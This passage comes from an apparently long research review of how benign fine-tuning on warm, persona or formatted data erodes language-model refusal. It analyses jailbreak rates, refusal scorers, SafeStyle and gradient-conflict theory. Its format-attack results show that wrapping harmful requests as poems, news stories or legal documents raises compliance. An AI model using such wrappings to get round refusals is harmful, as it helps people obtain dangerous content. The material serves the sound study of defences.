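All four data sets are emotional dialogue with no safety labels, yet Qwen's rate nearly doubled on one and fell slightly on another. Llama answered almost everything before training, so its drop to 51.33% reflects some new refusals rather than the preservation of existing ones. The data sets also differ in topic, length and authorship, and the experiment does not show which of these differences affected the results.

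For the second experiment, Cheung and Yang used ShareGPT conversations throughout and varied only the rewriting. Generic warmth training used the prompt of Ibrahim and colleagues on the assistant's replies. A "user-only" version made the user's messages sceptical and blunt without changing the request, and left the replies as they were. The full "paired" version also rewrote the replies to be warm, calm and de-escalating. These are the jailbreak rates:

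| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.33 | 60.67 | 38.00 | 95.67 |
| Generic warmth | 49.00 | 36.00 | 51.67 | 56.33 |
| User-only | 35.67 | 32.33 | 18.00 | 22.33 |
| Paired | 41.33 | 26.67 | 42.33 | 27.67 |

Generic warmth made two models less safe and two safer. The user-only data gave the lowest jailbreak rate on Qwen, SmolLM and Llama. With those data, Llama gained little warmth, Qwen lost some, and SmolLM gained as much as it did with the paired data. Adding the warm replies raised the jailbreak rate on all three models, most of all on SmolLM, from 18.00% to 42.33%. Llama and Qwen also became warmer, so warmth may have made them less safe even with disagreeable users. SmolLM became no warmer by the study's measure, so its rise must have some other cause.

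Cheung and Yang read these figures as showing that disagreeable users protect safety while the de-escalating replies supply warmth, but the design cannot establish this. The user-only models learned from ShareGPT's original replies, so they differ from the generic-warmth models both in having disagreeable users and in lacking warm replies. The study has no control with original users and original replies, which would separate the two differences. It also lacks a version with original users and de-escalating replies, which matters because the prompt for those replies told GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when needed and to avoid sycophantic agreement with unsafe framing. The replies may have improved safety for that reason alone.

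Cheung and Yang's claim that the paired data improve both safety measures on all four models is also somewhat overstated. Qwen's harmful response rate was higher with the paired data (37.74%) than with generic warmth training (32.08%). On both Qwen and SmolLM, the jailbreak rate was slightly higher with the paired data than with no training. After correction for multiple comparisons, only Llama's improvement in jailbreak rate over generic warmth is statistically significant. On Llama and Mistral, the paired models gained only about half as much warmth as the generic ones, so part of their safety advantage may come from learning the tone less well.

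The third experiment applied both kinds of rewriting to 1,000 mental-health conversations. The paired data did better than generic warmth on both measures for every model, with jailbreak rates of 8.00% against 25.00% on SmolLM and 66.00% against 74.00% on Qwen. This is the most consistent result in the study. But untrained Qwen scored 51.00% here and 40.00% in the first experiment, although the model was the same and its replies were generated without randomness. The 8-point gap between the two trained Qwen models is therefore weak evidence, since two measurements of the same untrained model differed by 11 points.

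### When an apology counts as a refusal

Both of Cheung and Yang's tests score replies by looking for stock phrases. In the first, a reply counts as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of about 30 phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". Harmless chat or a refusal worded differently therefore counts as a successful jailbreak, while a sympathetic apology followed by help can count as a failed one.

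Warmth training makes both mistakes more likely, and the published examples show how. When asked about torture, the paired model apologised and offered to help if the user explained further. When asked what a book might advise about approaching minors, it said it was "really sorry", disclaimed any expertise and offered other help. Neither reply is harmful, but in neither case did the model decline on the grounds that the request was harmful. The test ends after one reply, so it does not show how the model would respond if the user supplied the missing detail in the next message.

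Other studies have found that phrase matching can either undercount or overcount refusals. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, hand-labelled 1,040 replies from two Llama models under GCG attack and found 48 successful attacks. Phrase matching missed 7 of these and wrongly counted 27 other replies as successes, which made the models look less safe. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human raters on 80% of 200 replies and found more refusals than they did.

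*INSEP* (2026) provides evidence that the error varies between models, so a before-and-after comparison may not cancel it. On 500 harmful prompts, a phrase search and a language-model judge agreed on 88% of the replies from one fine-tuned model but only 65% from another, which tended to give evasive answers. The judge also made mistakes, such as recording a refusal when a model gave step-by-step advice on stealing a neighbour's Christmas decorations, apparently because the advice came with a caution.

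This problem probably affects the 75.00% figure for Qwen after EmpatheticDialogues the most. A model trained on short sympathetic exchanges may answer a request for a weapon with concern or small talk, which the scorer would count as a jailbreak. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) uses a set of 330 GPT-4o mini replies to attacks, excluding explicit refusals. Human annotators labelled only 73 of these as successful attacks, so counting every reply without a refusal as a success would have been wrong 78% of the time.

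StrongREJECT and JADES are better scorers. StrongREJECT first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the rest of the reply is. JADES splits the harmful request into parts and scores the answer to each. Mu found that StrongREJECT matched human labels on 89.5% of 400 replies and JADES on 92.3%. Cheung and Yang have published their code and data, so others could rescore their models this way. They used a trained classifier only in a pilot of 50 multi-turn attacks, where the rates were 6% (three conversations) for generic warmth and 2% (one conversation) for the paired data. In the example they print, the paired model avoided the attack by repeating nearly the same description of a hacking tool at every turn, which looks more like a damaged ability to converse than caution.

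### The angle between warmth and compliance

Cheung and Yang also looked for a mechanism in the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model processes text. They defined a "warmth direction" as the average activations for emotionally supportive exchanges minus those for neutral ones, and a "compliance direction" as the average for harmful requests the model answered minus the average for those it refused. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Cheung and Yang argue that if the directions overlap, training a model towards warmth also moves it towards compliance, and that the paired data should protect safety by reducing this overlap.

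Generic warmth training also reduced the overlap. On SmolLM, the average absolute cosine fell from 0.049 to 0.021 while the jailbreak rate rose from 38.00% to 51.67%. On Qwen, the cosine fell from 0.074 to 0.037 while the jailbreak rate rose from 40.33% to 49.00%. Under the proposed mechanism, less overlap should come with more safety, but both models became less safe. Compared with generic warmth training, the paired data lowered the cosine by a further 0.001 to 0.004 on three models but left it higher on Qwen.

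Differences of that size mean very little. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. Most of the measured values are not far above this, and the one large value, 0.846, comes from untrained Llama, which hardly refused anything. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so a model in which warmth and compliance point in opposite directions would score the same as one in which they align.

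Another weakness of the compliance direction is that Cheung and Yang sorted the harmful requests by whether untrained Llama had answered or refused them, again using the phrase search, and then used that sorting for every model. For Qwen and Mistral, the direction therefore reflects which requests Llama refused. Cheung and Yang rightly call the analysis exploratory. It also measures activations, not gradients, so it could not have confirmed gradient conflict even if the results had matched the prediction.

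### Requests in a trained format

Format training allows a cleaner test, because researchers can attach the same format to harmless and harmful requests. Xiao and colleagues first tested 36 chat models that they had not trained themselves. They took 2,134 harmful queries from seven test sets and had GPT-4o reduce each one to its harmful core, so that "Create a list of chemical warfare agents" became "chemical warfare agents". They then gave the models both versions. On 32 of the models, the attack success rate (ASR) was higher with the full wording, an effect they call ASR inflation. This inflation was not significantly related to a model's size or release date.

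However, shortening a query removes more than its style. A bare noun phrase is barely a request, and a model can answer it with a harmless definition. When GPT-4o shortened one query, it also dropped the conditions that the instructions be detailed and need no specialised tools. Xiao and colleagues ran a cleaner test by adding six formats to 50 harmful cores. The formats weakened refusal by very different amounts. The average attack success rate rose by 28.7 points for Shakespearean English, 13.4 for a news story and 10.2 for a poem, but by only 1.5 for a list. Asking for a legal document raised it on only 16 of the 36 models.

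Xiao and colleagues suspected that models come to treat a format as a sign of a harmless request when it appears mostly in harmless training data. They searched the public training data of the OLMo models and found that wording which helped an attack succeed was more common there. The fine-tuning experiments test this correlation directly.

They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on versions of the same 1,000 harmless instructions, for only about sixteen updates. Every version raised the attack success rate somewhat. List training raised it most overall, and a natural mixture of styles raised it least. The sharpest rises came on requests in the trained format, and mixing in instructions without a format reduced them. Whether the format phrase came at the start or the end made little difference.

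A backdoor, in which a model learns to react to an exact string of words whatever they mean, could produce a similar pattern. To check, Xiao and colleagues tested the list-trained model on harmful requests that asked for a list in other words, and the attack success rate still rose considerably. Training with the single word "Create" as a prefix, which specifies no format, had a much smaller effect. The model had apparently linked compliance with the idea of a list, not merely with a phrase.

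### SafeStyle

SafeStyle, the remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose, adds 50 safety examples to the fine-tuning data, in the same format as the rest. Each pairs a harmful request with a refusal. If the model is learning to write poems, the safety examples ask for harmful poems. The table shows the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on 10,000 instructions in each format. The test requests had the same format as the training data.

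| Format | No safety examples | Safety examples in mixed styles | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

For lists, ordinary safety examples worked almost as well as matching ones. For poems and legal documents, they left a clear gap that only matching examples closed. Qwen2.5-3B showed the largest effect. Legal training raised its attack success rate by 70.5 points. Safety examples in mixed styles reduced that rise to 44.5 points, and with SafeStyle the rate fell by 6.4 points instead. GPT-4o scored all these replies, and two other judges showed the same pattern for Llama.

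Adding SafeStyle examples sometimes reduced the quality gains from fine-tuning slightly. After poem training, Llama's win rate against reference answers in that format improved by 16.8 points with no safety examples and by 16.6 with SafeStyle. For legal documents, it improved by 19.7 and 16.4 points. Matching the style of the safety examples to the fine-tuning data matters less when those data are varied. On Dolly, a general instruction set of about 15,000 examples, training without safety examples raised Llama's attack success rate by 41.6 points. With safety examples, the rate instead fell below its pre-training-run level, by 3.7 points for mixed styles and 4.5 for SafeStyle.

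Training Llama on the news format raised its attack success rate by 34.2 points on requests for news stories but by only 0.8 points on the harmful queries in their original wording, so a tester who used only the original wording could easily overlook the damage. Legal training raised the rate by 52.3 points even on the original queries, so the damage can also spread well beyond the trained format.

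### What the data pair together

Xiao and colleagues compared sets of 50 safety examples in different styles for list and poem training. Only examples in the matching style fully preserved safety in both cases. Llama learned to write poems about equally well either way, so the poem format does not in itself require a loss of refusal. The loss depends on whether the data include refusals in that format. The warm refusals in Ibrahim and colleagues' data fit this account, as do the de-escalating replies in Cheung and Yang's, although Cheung and Yang's evidence is weaker because their study is missing controls.

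Unlike SaRFT, which adds a penalty to the loss, these remedies change only the training examples. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a refusal in the data adds a safety term to the ordinary loss. The gradient on the whole data set is an average over examples, so its dot product with the safety gradient is the average of the examples' individual contributions. For 50 safety examples to offset 10,000 ordinary ones that oppose safety, each would have to contribute 200 times as much in the safe direction as an ordinary example does in the unsafe one. This could happen if harmless poems weaken refusal only slightly while each refused request trains it directly, but Xiao and colleagues did not measure gradients, so this is a conjecture.

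By the same arithmetic, about 53% of updates at their batch size of 128 would contain no safety example. The gradient of any of those updates could conflict with the safety gradient, even in a run that ends with refusal intact. A safety gradient computed on plainly worded requests might also show no conflict with news training, even while the model was losing its ability to refuse to write a harmful news story.

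## Measurements of the angle between task and safety gradients

The experiments on characters, tone and format measured behaviour, not gradients. Several diagnostics can test whether the task gradient opposes the safety gradient, and they differ in the resources they need and in what they leave out.

### From a single angle to a full training run

The most common diagnostic is the cosine of the angle between the task gradient t and the safety gradient s:

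cos(t, s) = (t · s) / (‖t‖ ‖s‖),

where ‖t‖ is the length of t. For the earlier example of t = (3, 1) and s = (−1, 1), it is about −0.45. The extra cost is one forward and one backward pass on a batch of safety examples.

The cosine divides out the gradients' lengths, which makes models easier to compare but hides how much a step changes the safety loss. To first order, a gradient descent step of size h on the task loss raises the safety loss by −h ‖t‖ ‖s‖ cos(t, s), where t is the task gradient and s is the safety gradient. A cosine of −0.05 between long gradients can therefore raise the safety loss more than a cosine of −0.5 between short ones. The cosine also leaves out curvature and the rescaling that Adam applies.

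A trial step, which Fifty and colleagues proposed in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, captures both by recomputing the safety loss S after an update on a task batch. They express the result as an affinity:

Z = 1 − S(after the step) / S(before the step).

If the safety loss goes from 1.0 to 1.2, Z is −0.2. The method needs only forward passes for the safety loss, not its gradient, and the trial step can be the one Adam would take. But a single step changes the loss very little, so rounding and the choice of batch can outweigh the effect. The ratio also becomes unstable when the safety loss is close to zero.

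Fifty and colleagues devised the measure for image models, to decide which tasks should share a network. It produced better groupings than gradient cosines on nine facial attributes. The two did equally well on five tasks about indoor scenes, but computing the cosines took 140 more hours of GPU time. Measuring every ten steps worked as well as measuring every step. Measuring only during the first quarter of training improved on random groupings by 3.67% instead of 5.13%. In the earliest steps every task seemed to help every other, and differences appeared only later. A single measurement before persona training could likewise miss conflict that appears later.

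Negative transfer itself shows up only in complete training runs. *Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* uses the relative gain from joint training:

gain = (L_separate − L_joint) / L_separate.

To apply this to personas, a researcher could train one model on refusals alone and another on refusals plus persona data. If their safety losses were 0.20 and 0.26, the gain would be −0.3. This measure captures every effect of the persona data, including curvature, but doesn't show when or how the damage happened. It also describes a run that includes refusals, which are absent from ordinary persona training. Two objectives require only a few runs, but Fifty and colleagues had to train 511 networks to cover every combination of nine tasks.

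The diagnostics that need little compute are poor substitutes for the one that needs a lot. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) describes the relationship between conflict and negative transfer as poorly understood. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted the conflicting gradient pairs in each pass through the data and found that the count did not track performance well.

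### Scores for single examples

The same dot product can rank individual training examples by how far each would push the model away from safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, replace the safety gradient with two fixed directions. They train a copy of the model on harmful answers and call the resulting change in its weights the danger direction. A second copy, given further preference training for safety, supplies the safety direction. An example's score is

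score = Σ (u · d − u · v),

where u is the weight change that one step on the example would cause, and d and v are the danger and safety directions. Wang and colleagues scale all three to length 1 in each weight matrix and sum over the matrices. The method costs two extra training runs plus one gradient per example.

Models trained on 1,000 high-scoring and 1,000 low-scoring benign examples differed by 69 points in attack success rate when the scores were scaled, but by only 13 when they were not. Unscaled scores favour short answers because their gradients are long. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the fifth of examples with the longest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 201.7 for the fifth with the shortest gradients. Unscaled scores on role-play data could therefore pick out a character's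 one-line quips just because they are short.

The scores also depend on the weights at which the gradient is taken. Wang and colleagues compute them at weights where a small move along the danger or safety direction changes behaviour sharply. At less sensitive weights, the 69-point difference fell to 37 points.

They also projected the model's accumulated weight change onto the two directions during benign fine-tuning. When Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 general instructions, its weights moved steadily along the danger direction. Its safety score, from a separate reward model, fell from about 5 to 4 during the fast early movement, then below 1 as the movement slowed. The projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero throughout, so a researcher tracking only that direction would have seen no opposition while the safety score fell. One possible reason is that the safety direction comes from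 making an already safe model safer, and a model can lose its refusals without moving backwards along that direction.

### Two measurements that seem to disagree

Yi and colleagues, whose SafeGrad method removes the conflicting part of the task gradient, measured its cosine with the safety gradient as they added harmful examples to the task data:

| Harmful share of task data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
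|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that benign data do not conflict with safety and that conflict grows with the share of harmful data. Even entirely harmful data gave an angle of only about 99 degrees. The angles for mixed data add little independent evidence, because the gradient of a mixture is the weighted average of the gradients of its parts. Yi and colleagues do not say which safety loss they used, when in training they measured the angles or how many batches they averaged. By default, they fine-tune Gemma-3-4B with rank-8 LoRA and use SST2, a sentiment-classification data set, as the benign task.

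Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned on SST2 in *NeuronGuard*, using rank-32 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B. They report conflict in "a large fraction" of steps and plot the cosine over training, but give no percentage. Their task data contain no harmful examples, so something else must explain the difference from Yi and colleagues' 0.02.

The safety losses are one possible explanation. NeuronGuard, a method for making refusal harder to disable, adds together three terms: the cross-entropy of a stock refusal, the same cross-entropy with the neurons that best distinguish harmful from harmless requests switched off, and the KL divergence between the outputs with and without those neurons. A safety-trained model already refuses most harmful requests, so the first term may have only a small gradient. Refusing without those neurons is a new skill, and sentiment training could oppose learning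 it without opposing the refusals the model already gives.

The measured angle also depends on the stage of training. Gao and colleagues measured it throughout a run that trained both objectives. When such a run approaches a point where the sum of the two losses stops falling, the sum of the task gradient t and the safety gradient s is close to zero. Unless both gradients are themselves close to zero, they must then point in nearly opposite directions. Conflict late in joint training should therefore be expected with almost any pair of objectives, and is little evidence of whether the task data alone would have harmed safety.

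The two results may not contradict each other, since one is a single cosine and the other is a frequency. For example, if the cosine varied between batches in a bell curve with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the gradients would conflict in about 34% of batches.

Yi and colleagues' other results show why an average can mislead. Interpolating linearly between their first two cosines gives a value slightly above zero at 5% harmful data. Yet after ordinary fine-tuning on that mixture, the model gave unsafe answers to 34.9% of harmful prompts. At their batch size of 10, about 40% of batches would contain at least one harmful example, and their gradients could conflict sharply while the average stayed near zero.

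### A safety loss with no gradient at the start

SafeGrad's preferred safety loss, the KL divergence from the original model, has no gradient before training begins, so the angle does not exist there. To see why, let P₀(y) be the original model's probability for output y, and P(y) the current model's. The gradient of the divergence is

s = −Σ P₀(y) ∇ log P(y).

At the start of fine-tuning, P equals P₀. Since P(y) ∇ log P(y) equals ∇P(y), the sum becomes the gradient of ΣP(y), which is zero because ΣP(y) is always 1. The cosine is then undefined, because computing it would require dividing by a length of zero.

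A model with one parameter z illustrates this. The probability p of refusing is the logistic function of z, and the original model refuses with probability 0.9. The gradient of the KL loss with respect to z is then p − 0.9. This is zero at the start, so the angle is undefined there, and it reaches −0.3 once p has dropped to 0.6. The gradient of the cross-entropy of a refusal is p − 1, which is −0.1 at the start, so the angle is defined from the first step.

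Software may still print a cosine at step zero, but it is only noise, because dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or rounding makes the two copies of the model differ slightly.

Shortly after fine-tuning starts, the sign of the dot product between the KL gradient and the task gradient t is nearly predetermined. For a small change in the weights, the KL gradient is approximately the Fisher information matrix F multiplied by that change. One plain gradient step of size h changes the weights by −ht, so the dot product is about −h tᵀFt, which cannot be positive. If the next batch has a similar task gradient, the two gradients will therefore conflict whenever the first step altered the model's outputs on the safety prompts, whether it made refusal less likely or more likely. A negative cosine under this loss shows that training continues to move the model away from its original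 behaviour. A researcher needs cross-entropy on refusals or a direct test to find out whether that movement is unsafe.

### How to read a small cosine

A cosine such as 0.02 is better judged against the variation between batches than against the cosine of two random directions. With 20 million LoRA weights, the cosine of two random directions would typically lie within about 0.0002 of zero, so almost any real pair of gradients would look significant by comparison.

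Each batch gradient combines an average direction, shared by all batches of its kind, with noise from the examples that happen to be in it. The noise pulls every cosine towards zero. If it is independent between batches, two batches of the same kind show how strong the effect is, and a standard correction recovers the underlying cosine:

corrected cosine ≈ cos(t, s) / √(cos(t₁, t₂) × cos(s₁, s₂)),

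where t₁ and t₂ come from separate task batches and s₁ and s₂ from separate safety batches. Suppose two persona batches have a cosine of 0.1 with each other and two safety batches a cosine of 0.4. A measured value of −0.05 then corresponds to about −0.25. If two safety batches barely agree with each other, there is no stable safety direction for a persona to oppose.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report that the safety gradient is concentrated in a few directions, and that the dominant ones are nearly opposite to the gradients of harmful examples. This is much stronger opposition than SafeGrad's cosine of −0.16 for harmful data, but the two results may be compatible, because comparing dominant directions leaves out most of the noise that a cosine over entire gradients includes.

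Gradients from different examples of the same task can also conflict. In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) trained image models and compared the gradients of different tasks on the same image with those of the same task on different images. They found no consistent sign that tasks conflict more than examples do. On street scenes, the variation between tasks fell entirely within the variation between examples, while on photographs of faces the pattern was mostly reversed. Gradient lengths consistently differed more between tasks than between examples. Conflict between a persona batch and a safety batch is therefore weak evidence that the two objectives conflict unless it exceeds the conflict between two persona batches.

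For large language models, *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflict is rare when training on several tasks, whereas *SPICE* (2026) reports that it is prevalent among training examples. Besides comparing tasks rather than examples, *PiKE* defines conflict more narrowly, counting a task as conflicting only if its gradient opposes the gradient of the total loss. The total includes the task's own loss, so two gradients of equal length with a cosine of −0.16 conflict with each other, but neither conflicts with their sum.

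Subtracting an average changes what the sign of a gradient similarity means. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the gradients of 800 examples from two data sets of insecure code, one of them framed as educational, and centred the similarities on their averages. Centring makes clusters easier to see, but a negative value then means only that two examples are less alike than average.

The angle between two gradients also depends on the prompts used to compute them. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) tested this on models that predict properties of molecules. When the gradients for two properties came from the same molecules, their cosines had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured relationships between the properties. The correlation weakened as the overlap between the sets of molecules shrank. Persona and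 safety gradients nearly always come from different prompts, so part of any angle between them reflects the difference between everyday and harmful questions.

The result can depend more on which weights are compared than on which data are used. Bach and colleagues compared the gradients of benign examples with the direction from the safety-trained weights to the pretrained ones. Over all weights, the cosine was about 0.006. In one matrix of a Qwen2.5 model's last layer, it was 0.029, or 0.119 when they counted only the 1,000 entries that safety training had changed most. In the middle layers, it was close to zero. They take the positive values in the last layer as tentative evidence that some examples pull the model back towards its pretrained state. But training moves against the gradient, so under their published definition a positive cosine means a step away from the pretrained weights.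 The difference between the two sets of weights also need not match the gradient of any safety loss.

Conflict can also vary within a layer. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, scored each attention head, a unit that controls which earlier tokens the model draws on, by combining the gradient angle with the effect of switching the head off. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B safety training in only a quarter of its heads at a time. Training the highest-scoring quarter lowered the model's average on tests of general ability from 66.1 to 56.0, while training the lowest-scoring quarter lowered it to 61.3, with similar gains in safety. A cosine over the whole model would average these heads together. Because the scores depend on more than the angle, the result does not show that the angle alone predicts the loss of general ability.

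With LoRA, the measured cosine depends partly on random initialisation. LoRA multiplies two thin matrices, B and A, and usually starts B at zero and A at random values. While B is zero, changing A has no effect, so A's gradient is zero and B's gradient is the full matrix's gradient compressed through the random A. The cosine at the first step is therefore a noisy estimate of the full-weight cosine for the adapted matrices. Wang and colleagues convert each LoRA step into the change it makes to the full matrix, which at least allows comparisons between runs.

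### What a measurement on persona data would need

No published study appears to have measured the angle between task and safety gradients on data that teach a character, tone or format. The role-play experiments of Zhao and colleagues are a good starting point.

A sound measurement would include several of those roles, such as Freddy Krueger and Gaston, whose models refused least, and Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine, whose models refused most. Each role would also need the matched control trained on plain answers, because Guo and colleagues found that benign data can weaken refusal even when chosen for low conflict. Comparing the two would show how much more the in-character data conflict with safety than the plain data do.

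The safety loss could be the cross-entropy on the original model's refusals to two sets of harmful requests. One set should use plain wording and the other address the character, since persona training may weaken refusal only when the model is addressed as the character. At each checkpoint, the researcher would draw perhaps twenty batches of each kind and record the cosines between task and safety gradients, the gradient lengths, and the agreement between batches of the same kind, for the whole model and by layer. Repeating this with several random LoRA initialisations and one run on the full weights would show how far the results depend on the training method.

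Each role needs only about fifty updates, so the researcher could also record the dot product of every update with the safety gradient. For small steps, these products add up to the total change in the safety loss. If the loss rose, some updates must have conflicted with the safety objective, so finding conflict somewhere in the run would prove little. The timing of the conflict and its size relative to the control would be more informative.

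Refusal needs testing at the same checkpoints, with a judge that recognises refusals made in character. If the gradient-conflict explanation is right, Krueger's and Gaston's data should conflict with safety more than their controls do, Hawking's and Catherine's should show a smaller excess, and the excess should appear before refusal falls. The explanation would fail for Krueger if that model stopped refusing while its data conflicted with safety no more than the plain answers did.

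## Theory of how refusal can decline without initial conflict

Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.02 between the task and safety gradients on benign data, so the two were almost at right angles. A step at right angles to the safety gradient leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. However, Springer and colleagues argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (February 2026) that training can still weaken refusal later, because the task gradient changes direction as the weights move. Their theory covers fine-tuning in general, and they did not test it on persona data.

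### Sensitive directions in the weights

Most small changes to a model's weights barely affect its answers to harmful requests, but a few affect them strongly. The Fisher information matrix, F, shows which changes matter. F is the average of vvᵀ over prompts x and answers y drawn from the model, where v is the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the weights.

If the weights change by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the old and new models is about ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. In the one-parameter model used earlier, the probability of refusing is the logistic function of z and starts at 0.9, so the Fisher information there is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If z falls by 0.5, the approximation gives a divergence of about ½ × 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.011, and the exact value is 0.013.

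With many weights, F has eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to one another. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how sensitive the outputs are to movement in that direction. Springer and colleagues call the space spanned by the most sensitive directions the sensitive subspace. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues) uses the same formula to set a safety budget, under which an update is acceptable if ½ δᵀFδ stays below a chosen limit. The acceptable updates form an ellipsoid that is narrow in the sensitive directions and long in the others.

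Fine-tuning often damages refusal, but it would almost never do so if it moved the weights in a random direction, the case Springer and colleagues consider first. With n weights and d sensitive directions, only about d/n of the squared length of a random move would fall in the sensitive subspace. For ten sensitive directions among a billion weights, that is one part in 100 million. They argue that this prediction fails because it wrongly assumes that updates are random and that the sensitive directions stay fixed.

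Dropping the first assumption could be enough, because structured updates might move directly along the sensitive directions without following a curved path. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues develop a theory of this simpler kind for fine-tuning spillover, their term for unintended changes far from the training examples. Under a squared-error loss, they prove a lower bound on spillover that depends on how much the weight directions involved in the new examples overlap with those behind other behaviour.

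### The Alignment Instability Condition

The theory of Springer and colleagues is about the harder case, in which the initial overlap is close to zero. Let g be the task gradient at the start of fine-tuning. Let H be the Hessian of the task loss, the matrix that gives the rate at which the gradient changes as each weight moves. Let P be the projection that keeps only the part of a vector inside the sensitive subspace. The Alignment Instability Condition holds when the starting weights have three properties:

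- Low-rank sensitivity: d eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and all the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
- Initial orthogonality: the part of the task gradient in the sensitive subspace is tiny, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- Curvature coupling: the task gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace as training proceeds, so ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ. The factor F^½ gives more weight to more sensitive directions.

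To see how these combine, imagine training in very small steps, and let t be the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The weights move with velocity −g. The gradient changes at a rate of H times the velocity, so the acceleration is Hg. As with any accelerating object, the position after a short time is

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg.

Initial orthogonality makes the first term nearly irrelevant to safety. Curvature coupling means that the second carries the weights into the sensitive subspace by a weighted distance of at least ½γt². Springer and colleagues assume that the model starts at its safety optimum, where the safety loss has no slope, so the loss is about half the square of that distance:

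½ × (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the safety loss by sixteen. The loss is barely noticeable at first and then grows rapidly, and Springer and colleagues suggest that this explains reports of refusal holding for several steps and then collapsing. But if the model always outputs its most probable token, refusal can also stop abruptly while the underlying probabilities change smoothly.

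### A worked example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, with

task loss = (a − 1)²/2 + 0.5ab + b²/2

safety loss = 50b².

Training starts at (a, b) = (0, 0), where the task gradient is (−1, 0). The first step increases a and does not change b. Safety depends only on b, and the safety gradient, (0, 100b), is zero at the start, so there is no initial conflict.

The term 0.5ab changes this, because a negative b lowers the task loss once a is positive. The Hessian has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), so Hg = (−1, −0.5), and b is about −0.25t² early in training. The safety loss is then about 50 × (0.25t²)² = 3.125t⁴, or 0.005 at t = 0.2 and 0.08 at t = 0.4. The exact values are lower, at 0.004 and 0.048, because higher-order terms slow the drift. If training runs to completion, b settles at −2/3 and the safety loss reaches 22.2.

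The two gradients do not conflict at the start, but by t = 0.2 the cosine between them is about −0.10. With very small steps, the safety loss can rise only while the gradients conflict. The theory is therefore better seen as a description of how conflict can develop when there is none at first than as an alternative to the gradient-conflict explanation.

### Limits of the fourth-power result

The result applies only within a window of time. Unless ε is zero, direct movement into the sensitive subspace grows in proportion to t, and at first it can outweigh the bend, which grows as t². The lower bound is uninformative until the bend exceeds this direct movement, and it stops holding once t is large enough for higher-order terms to dominate.

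The published proof also has a gap because it approximates the safety loss by a quadratic, which leaves an error of order t³. For small t, this error is larger than t⁴ (0.001 compared with 0.0001 at t = 0.1) and could cancel the predicted rise. The two-weight example avoids the problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. In general, the t³ error vanishes if movement along g leaves the probability of every safe answer unchanged to first order. But the curvature of the model's log-probabilities then contributes to the t⁴ term. The proof omits this contribution, which could strengthen or cancel the drift. Fourth-power growth is therefore plausible early on, but the proof does not establish it for every model that meets the three conditions.

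### The overlap score

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, used a random projection to compress the gradient for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers, and built a separate Fisher matrix for each weight matrix. The eigenvalues fell steeply in every layer, which they took as confirmation of low-rank sensitivity. However, a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so only the decline among those 100 is evidence.

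Guo and colleagues made a more informative comparison, using 100 safety prompts and 100 science questions. On average, the largest eigenvalue in each block of weights accounted for 49% of the sum of the top 64 for safety, but only 27% for science. Sensitivity therefore seems more concentrated for refusal than for at least one other skill.

To predict damage, Springer and colleagues used an overlap score, uᵀFu, where u is the compressed weight change from fine-tuning and F is the Fisher matrix before fine-tuning. The score is twice the safety loss that the quadratic formula predicts. They fine-tuned both models on seven data sets, six of which had 100 examples each. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' answers to the 520 AdvBench requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

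| Training data | Qwen3, all weights | Qwen3, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
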